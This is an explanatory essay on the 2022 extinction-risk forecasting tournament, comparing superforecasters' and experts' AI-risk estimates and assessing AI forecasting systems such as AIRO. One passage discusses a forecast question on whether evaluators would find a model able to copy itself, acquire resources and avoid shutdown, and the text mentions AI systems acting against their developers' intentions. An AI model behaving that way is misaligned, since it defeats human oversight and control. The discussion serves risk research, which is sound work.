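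The organisers awarded prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon enough to score, and used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Reciprocal scoring was designed for teams that can't communicate, but in the XPT the two groups ended up on the same teams. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

### What the two groups predicted

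The table gives median forecasts for 2100. For a specific risk, "experts" means the specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
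| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | about 1 |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year | 2–3% | 25% | about 10 |

Before the tournament, Karger thought experts might turn out to be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities. The experts agreed with the superforecasters on natural causes, such as asteroids, which counts against that idea. It isn't strong evidence, though, because both groups may have looked up how often large asteroids hit the Earth. They had no such rate to look up for nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI.

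How far apart the groups look also depends on the measure. As a ratio, they disagreed about extinction from nuclear war almost as much as about extinction from AI, but in percentage points the gap for AI was more than five times as large. Karger thinks the right measure depends on the decision. In a cost-benefit calculation, an eightfold difference in probability becomes an eightfold difference in the value of reducing the risk. But a government that wants the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5% would need to know that the superforecasters thought it was already below that level, while the experts thought it was more than twice as high.

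The groups agreed about AI more than their extinction forecasts suggest. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. The experts thought an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters thought this would happen by 2050. The two groups disagreed about the consequences of AI, which is why their forecasts of explosive economic growth differed about tenfold.

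A survey after the tournament supports this reading. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among the people who answered, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. These ratios are rough because only about two dozen experts answered and the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had.

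Many arguments for a low number were about how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. Some teams pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, far above the tournament's limit of 5,000 survivors, and that some isolated tribes don't depend on the outside world. Participants with higher forecasts expected AI to keep improving quickly, doubted that its developers could give it the right goals, and thought people would hand it control of important systems for efficiency. More sceptical participants expected progress to slow, or regulation to keep dangerous systems out of use.

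The disagreement had little effect on how participants would divide money and researchers' time among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. The only exception was that superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear weapons than to AI when asked how they would divide $50 billion if the world were spending nothing on any of the risks.

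### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants and despite the prizes for persuasion. If each group had considered the other equally credible, both should have moved towards an intermediate figure. For extinction caused by AI, the groups' forecasts were 0.38% and 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.1%. Neither group moved nearly that far.

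In the 2025 journal version, Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners who adjusted their beliefs to fit clues about the distant future. They say it is less puzzling if people with limited time and attention looked for evidence that they were already right, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

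The first of those findings can be explained without bias. Someone who expects the danger to come from AI systems that don't exist yet should give alarming forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for the next two years. The overestimates are better evidence of some kind of bias, since the worried participants were wrong about something the organisers could check. But both findings concern only the worried participants. Sceptics were just as unlikely to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100, and they may have been looking for confirmation too.

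The tournament's design may also have made participants less willing to change their minds. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified, AI-written comparison of the paper's two versions, quotes a passage where the researchers consider this. They had borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts forecast in several rounds and see each other's reasoning, usually anonymously. In the XPT, however, participants weren't necessarily anonymous after the first stage. The researchers concede that this may have been a mistake, because people change their minds more easily when they haven't publicly committed to a position, and suggest making forecasts anonymous at every stage next time.

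Participants had more practical explanations. One said that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been working for months and posting was no longer required. The same person thought other causes were stronger, including bias on both sides, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people tribal. Another had never changed their mind in a comment thread and kept wanting to arrange a call. A third spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited so long for feedback that they had forgotten the details when it came. This participant knew their dozen or so teammates mostly as anonymous usernames, which suggests that anonymity has a drawback too.

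The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He wanted to focus on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the latest round of hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

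ChatGPT was released a month after the tournament, which should have helped if hype was the main obstacle. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their forecasts.

As with superforecasters, experts who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. This may reflect better judgment, or it may be another way of describing the overestimates discussed above. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate is likely to guess too high for others and score poorly. The measure would then favour low estimates whatever the true risk was.

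### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (the total presumably counts each deadline as a separate question). The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain it.

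Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical one at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So the participants had some skill, although they also had months to work on their answers and discussed them with others.

Individual participants were still less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a forecaster who thinks hard about what might be different this time will often do worse than one who just applies a simple rule.

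Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical forecaster to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, but they didn't beat a forecast that extended the existing trend. On these questions, combining forecasts improved accuracy by more than five times the largest difference between the groups, so for a panel organiser, asking several people mattered more than which kind of people they asked.

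The average also hides opposite errors on AI and climate technology. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred. MATH tests mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
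| Gold-level result at the 2025 mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were surprised as well, but they had given each outcome two to four times as much probability. The four outcomes weren't independent tests, because all of them resulted from language models improving surprisingly fast. If they amount to a single test, the evidence favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios, as if the tests were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

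The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

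Both results could arise because specialists expect their field to change quickly, which makes their forecasts better when it does and worse when it doesn't. If so, the groups' similar overall accuracy depends on the mix of questions, and a tournament with more questions about AI and fewer about hydrogen might have put the experts ahead. Karger had predicted a muddled result like this in September 2024. He already expected that both groups had underestimated the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of that year, with the superforecasters' $35 million further off than the experts' $65 million.

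### Why accuracy didn't favour either view of extinction

The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. It sorted them into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

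Within the tournament, people with better short-run accuracy didn't give systematically lower risks. This undermines a common argument for the superforecasters' low numbers, which rests on their record of accurate short-run forecasts. It equally weakens the argument that the AI results vindicate the 6%. It also casts some doubt on using people's skill at predicting others' forecasts as a substitute for accuracy, because that skill, unlike accuracy about the world, went with lower estimates of risk.

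A correlation near zero doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to judging extinction, because 38 questions measure accuracy poorly. Luck weakens any correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting skill. In the 2011–2015 tournament, poll forecasters' rankings had a correlation of only 0.38 from one season to the next, with at least 85 questions a season. Suppose the reliability here was 0.25. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and a low estimate of risk would then appear as 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation that researchers can distinguish from chance, so they would miss it about half the time. Many participants also answered only some of the questions, which makes their scores noisier still.

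Most of the superforecasters had also qualified through their accuracy, and the experts were about as accurate, so there was less variation in skill and any correlation between accuracy and estimates of extinction risk was harder to detect. A study that included much weaker forecasters might find one, but it might only show that people who forecast carelessly also do so on questions about extinction.

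The questions may be the biggest limitation. Karger's team found that the short-run forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI barely differed from those of the least worried third. If the worried group had given some development a 40% chance and the unworried group 35%, a reader who initially considered the groups equally likely to be right should put the chance that the worried group is right at 53% if the development happens and 48% if it doesn't. Even dozens of such questions would change the reader's view only slightly if related ones tend to resolve together. Karger compares the problem to standing near the start of a curve that may be flat or exponential, when the two still look alike.

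Faster AI progress also need not mean a much higher risk of extinction. The superforecasters underestimated progress on the benchmarks, so they should probably expect powerful AI sooner than they did in 2022. But in the survey after the tournament, even assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 raised their extinction estimate only to 1%. Learning that it would come much earlier might raise the estimate further, since there would be less time to prepare. To reach the experts' 6%, they would probably also have to judge the technology more dangerous, and a mathematics test provides little evidence of how dangerous it is.

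More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1, whereas the opposite result would favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would. The institute will also test whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years have different views about extinction.

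Until then, users of the forecasts have to choose between the groups on other grounds. Karger thinks the superforecasters' record is a good reason to trust them if the future resembles the past, but that specialists have the advantage if only people at the frontier can follow how fast a technology is changing. Some readers of the results argued that general forecasting skill helps less with AI than with geopolitics, because AI is technical and unprecedented while geopolitics has plenty of past cases. Others replied that an AI could drive humanity extinct only by winning some kind of conflict, and that superforecasters know more about conflicts than software researchers do. Each argument seems right about a different part of the question, which is a reason to ask forecasters about each part separately.

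Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between 1% and 6%, since both groups' estimates could be too high, or both too low. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against the chance that it enables a biological catastrophe. It treats the tournament as the gold standard for forecasts of such catastrophes, but cautions that the forecasts aren't necessarily correct. According to Rodriguez, the paper's results depend heavily on which group's numbers it uses.

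### Complaints about the participants and the method

Some participants were unimpressed by the others. One estimated that only a third of their group joined the discussion and recalled a member who said humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Others saw forecasters give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, or predict that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. One participant believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster despite their having no forecasting record.

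A few absurd answers would hardly have moved the medians. Widespread low effort would be a bigger problem, but the large lead over the public on the resolved questions makes that seem unlikely. Low effort could still have weakened the debate, since one person's careless notes waste everyone else's time. Another participant said the best discussions came late in the tournament, after some of the critics had stopped taking part.

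Participants on both sides complained about a lack of expertise. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial knowledge of machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. A less worried participant thought that most of the worried people understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their views. Each saw only a small part of the tournament, which did include published researchers from leading AI laboratories. But the 32 AI experts were spread over many teams, so many superforecasters may never have argued at length with one.

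The tournament also lost 51% of its experts, compared with 19% of its superforecasters. Of the 111 people who completed all four stages, 72 were superforecasters and 39 were experts. Had the missing experts stayed, their forecasts could have put the group's final median almost anywhere. The researchers reduced this problem by including the forecasts of people who left in the relevant analyses, but those forecasts came from earlier in the debate. If the experts most open to persuasion were also the busiest, and so more likely to leave, the tournament would have underestimated how much experts can change their minds.

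Participants also chose whether to join, which may have skewed the sample. One reader suggested that spending months debating existential risk with strangers is normal for a superforecaster but odd for an academic, so the experts who accepted may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. Karger thinks the bias could go either way. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to forecast them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than other superforecasters. He is less concerned about bias among the experts because their estimates resemble those in earlier surveys, though those surveys may have attracted the same kind of people.

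Superforecasters aren't the only accurate forecasters, and the 0.38% comes from just one community of good forecasters. Another reader noticed that Samotsvety and Metaculus had both done very well in a popular forecasting contest and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk, though the reader admitted that this was a tiny, hand-picked sample.

In 2024 The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, released two assessments of the 2023 working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers' criticisms included a lack of training for participants, too little attention to drop-out, and weak statistical analysis. The researchers didn't reply in writing. The journal version added the discussion of the Delphi method and made the data easier to reuse, but its statistical methods changed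 little. Other reviewers may have prompted the changes, since the journal accepted the paper only a few months after the assessments appeared.

One of the statistical complaints was that the confidence intervals didn't capture the real uncertainty. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the participants and seeing how much the median changed. For the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk, the top of the interval was only about twice the bottom. The interval measures how much the answer would vary if the organisers recruited another set of similar people. It doesn't measure how likely the estimate is to be right, because it leaves out any bias that the whole group shares. Experts answering the same question said 6%, so a reader who takes the interval as the range of plausible risks will be far too confident.

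The reviewers also asked whether showing participants earlier estimates had influenced their answers. The material on AI risk listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the best-known high estimates, of around 10%, as the upper limit of respectable opinion and stayed below them. The list can't explain the disagreement between the groups, since the superforecasters saw it too and still put the risk at 0.38%. But it could have raised both groups' estimates or lowered those of the most worried participants. The organisers could have tested this by showing the list to only half the participants.

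### What the disagreement about AI is about

The institute's follow-up project brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics to find out why the debate had failed. According to Karger, the concerned group initially put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The figures of 20% and 0.12% described earlier appear to be their final estimates. The researchers considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: people had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, they expected different things to happen in the next few years, they agreed about the near future but not about later decades, or they had different views of the world that went well beyond AI.

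Poor engagement now looks unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic, and Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end. He sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, though critics could always say so. The result is also the institute's best reply to complaints about effort in the XPT, because a smaller, more focused group with one subject still hardly converged.

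Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either, which disappointed Karger. The researchers asked participants how they would change their estimates if various things happened by 2030. On average, the answer to the most useful question would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

One of these questions shows why a dramatic event can be a poor way to settle an argument. It asked whether independent testers such as the organisation METR would conclude that a leading AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. For their beliefs to be consistent, their estimate if it didn't happen would have to be

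(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 = 0.091%

The sceptics therefore expected, with 99% confidence, that their final estimate would be almost the same as their initial one. The concerned group would also change its estimate in response to the test. Another question that mattered to them was whether two major powers would declare war and fight for at least a year by 2030, perhaps because governments at war would rush to build more powerful AI.

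The remaining explanations fit the results better. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI systems would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The two groups may have pictured different things, since a system could meet that definition without transforming the world as much as the concerned group expected. Their similar thousand-year estimates also suggest that they disagreed mainly about timing.

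Differences in worldview could explain why the sceptics expected the danger to come later. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks, although the technologies have little in common. Some people may see civilisation as fragile, while others expect governments and companies to notice problems and respond in time. If so, a forecast about AI depends partly on how well the forecaster thinks institutions cope with danger, and a balanced panel would need people with both views.

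## Whether AI forecasters can replace the human panel

The 2022 tournament took 169 people about four months. An AI forecaster can answer the same kind of question in minutes, and by 2026 the best ones were about as accurate as top human forecasters on events a few months away. If they were as accurate in forecasting extinction, organisers would have little need for a human panel.

### How an AI forecaster works

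Most AI forecasters combine a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that guides it through a research procedure. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes asking one from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system started three helper agents and, after five minutes and at a cost of $8, gave a probability of 7% and listed 212 sources. Its explanation was that several unlikely things would all have to happen, including the development of treatments that work against more than 200 viruses and people's willingness to use them for a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the forecasts can't be checked against the outcome until 2040.

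Other systems use several models. Cassi AI's forecaster splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and filters out old or irrelevant results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several language models then make forecasts, and another analyzes their reasoning and produces the final probability.

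Repeated runs also help, because a model often gives different answers to the same question, though they can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Metaculus's simple bots forecast each question five times and combine the results (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, 2026). In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models about the risk from AI. Consistent differences between models and their settings explained only about 54% of the variation in single answers, but 85% of the variation in averages of five runs.

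Unlike trainers of human forecasters, developers can give an AI system only the information available on some past date, see how well it would have forecast what came next, change its instructions and try again.

### The contests with top human forecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main benchmark for AI forecasters. New questions come out every two weeks, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series. One generated question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

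Thirty-nine superforecasters provided the human baseline in July 2024, with about eight answers to each of 200 questions. Their median beat the best language model (p < 0.001), which did about as well as the median member of the public. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger updated the results in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and found superforecasters still modestly ahead.

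In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, which is almost no evidence that it was less accurate. As of August 11, it scored 76.6 on the market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant 50% scores 50, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*.

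Good Judgment, whose business competes with AI forecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters answered only once, two years earlier. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

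The benchmark shows forecasters the market's price, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in extinction risk. Dominus calculates that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, barely better than always forecasting 50%. These models are simpler than Cassi's system, but the result shows how much a model's apparent skill can depend on seeing human forecasts.

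The same analysis contains a rare comparison of a human panel with the markets and platforms. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters were more accurate than the market prices, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100 on the scale from 0 to 1. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.017). But the superforecasters had seen the price from ten days earlier, and they cited it in some of their explanations. The result therefore suggests that a panel can improve on a market price it has seen, but doesn't show whether it could beat the market without seeing the price.

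Live contests avoid the problem of the old baseline. On September 5, 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting competition. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the people who enter aren't necessarily the best human forecasters.

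Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros, face the ten best bots on the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

The bots' average score against the Pros was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, roughly equivalent to giving 41% to outcomes that the Pros gave 50%. In summer 2026 the average was −0.26, equivalent to 49.9% against 50% (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

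### An automated panel for catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), that applies these abilities to the questions in the 2022 tournament. AIRO collects estimates of the chance of various disasters from four leading language models and publishes the unweighted median. At its launch on September 11, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

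AIRO forecasts catastrophes from any cause and from AI specifically, over periods from six months to 2100, and the chance that AI leaves humans permanently powerless. It also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Economic damage can count in place of deaths, as in the threshold of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in losses. The launch white paper also includes preliminary forecasts of the risk under different policies.

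The closest human comparison is the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. AIRO and LEAP use similar definitions. AIRO's covers an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, and its AI questions also require AI to be the proximate cause. LEAP's definition, like the 2022 tournament's, requires more than 10% of humanity to die within five years.

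| Outcome | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AIRO as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.6 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% | 1.9 |

Different expectations about AI progress might explain the threefold gap, which is too large to plausibly come from the small differences in definition. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts gave the 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 mentioned earlier, which are close to AIRO's figures. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in that scenario. AI's share is almost the same in AIRO's forecasts (12.3 of 19 percentage points). The models' higher forecasts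 may therefore reflect faster expected progress rather than greater expected danger from powerful AI.

AIRO's median also depends on only four forecasts. The models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and the median is the average of the middle two. Suppose those were both 6%. If a model that agreed with Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to 3.75% even if nothing in the world had changed. Such replacements will be common, because AIRO selects the highest-scoring models on an index of general ability, keeping one from each model family. Harford, writing less than two weeks after the launch, gave the 2050 figure as under 5%. The dashboard publishes each model's forecast separately, so readers can check where a change came from.

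That selection rule also weakens the link to the accuracy results, because none of the four is the Cassi system that scored highest on ForecastBench. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

### Cheaper questions, and more of them

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times. FutureSearch's AI forecast of colds cost $8, and at that price $10,000 would buy 1,250 forecasts. Metaculus's Autocast tool will now attempt almost any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes using it to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

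The savings matter most for work that would be impractical to repeat with people. A Delphi study, in which experts forecast over repeated rounds, typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with language models playing five different specialists, and the mediator with another model. They could then rerun a study of sea-level rise with observations published after the original experts had answered. AIRO's forecasts can likewise be updated as news comes in.

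An organiser could also use an AI panel to test how much a question's wording matters. Trying dozens of versions on a set of language models would cost very little, and the public's 750,000-fold drop shows why the test would be worth doing. Kauk's survey used a single English prompt, so it can't show whether the models' answers are more stable than the public's.

### Four models, or one opinion four times

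Models are cheap to add to a panel, but agreement among them may mean little. The 241 models in Kauk's survey gave a median risk of 10% that AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. Models released since March 2026 agreed with one another even more closely than older ones did.

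These models were trained on much of the same text, including surveys of expert opinion on AI. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters are mentioned in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the 10% estimate is unlikely to be an independent judgment and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, adjusted by the companies' later training. By the crowd-size formula given earlier, adding models with the same errors would hardly improve the estimate.

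AIRO's figures raise the same suspicion. Its 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost identical to the 12% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament, and its 19% for any catastrophe is close to the experts' 20%. The superforecasters gave 2.13% and 9%. The models may have learned the experts' widely published numbers, or reached similar ones because AI has advanced faster than the superforecasters expected. The match could also be a coincidence. In Kauk's survey, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, so the models aren't all repeating one figure.

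One way to investigate is to withhold information and see how the forecasts change. Lorenz and Fritz asked their panels to predict how often AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks. On one set of tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.97 when the panels knew the agents and tasks, and −0.22 when they didn't. The panels were evidently using what they knew about particular agents. Removing published extinction estimates from a model's training data would be a similar test, but only a company that trains models could easily run it.

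Larger AI panels can do worse than smaller ones. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. Choosing members by track record matters for AI panels as well as human ones, but no AI has a track record of forecasting extinction.

### Questions that AI forecasters haven't been tested on

AI forecasters have earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but it began in 2024, so the first ten-year questions will resolve in 2034. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgment probably still has an edge over periods of years, though AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test. Better short-run scores might not help much in choosing between risk estimates, because accuracy and risk estimates were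 uncorrelated in the 2022 tournament.

Harford suggests that AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, which people can observe, may reveal something about the larger risks. Those forecasts would help if small disasters led to large ones at a known rate. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, but only a 2% chance of a catastrophe by then. A forecaster could predict the smaller events well without knowing how often they would grow into catastrophes.

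In November 2026, after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander listed types of question that AI may or may not be able to forecast well. Three of these types are directly relevant to AIRO.

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. The institute tested AI on these about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers thought AI had since improved but was still behind top superforecasters, and they expected better measurements within months. AIRO already publishes conditional forecasts. Each model was told to assume that the best AI system's score on the ability index in six months would reach a level the model gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which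 would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Causal questions are harder still. Fast progress and a higher risk of catastrophe might both result from weak regulation, in which case slowing progress by some other means would reduce the risk by less than that factor implies. An AI could try to separate the causes by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for software. The institute is testing this method in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ, which nobody can do with a real AI policy.

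The third type is forecasting AI progress. In early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did in September. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that such misses show a real weakness. If the weakness is real, it affects any forecast of an AI catastrophe, because the danger depends partly on how capable AI becomes.

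### When everyone consults the same machines

AI forecasters are also changing the human sources they might replace. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. One trader's success is weak evidence about AI traders in general, but a Preseen co-founder told The Straits Times that AI would soon dominate consumer prediction markets (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, top human forecasters already use AI for research.

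Consulting AI should make market prices and panel forecasts more accurate on ordinary questions. On extinction, a human panel, a market and an AI dashboard could agree because all three relied on the same few models. An organiser who wants people's forecasts as a check on AI would need to collect them before the panel consults AI.
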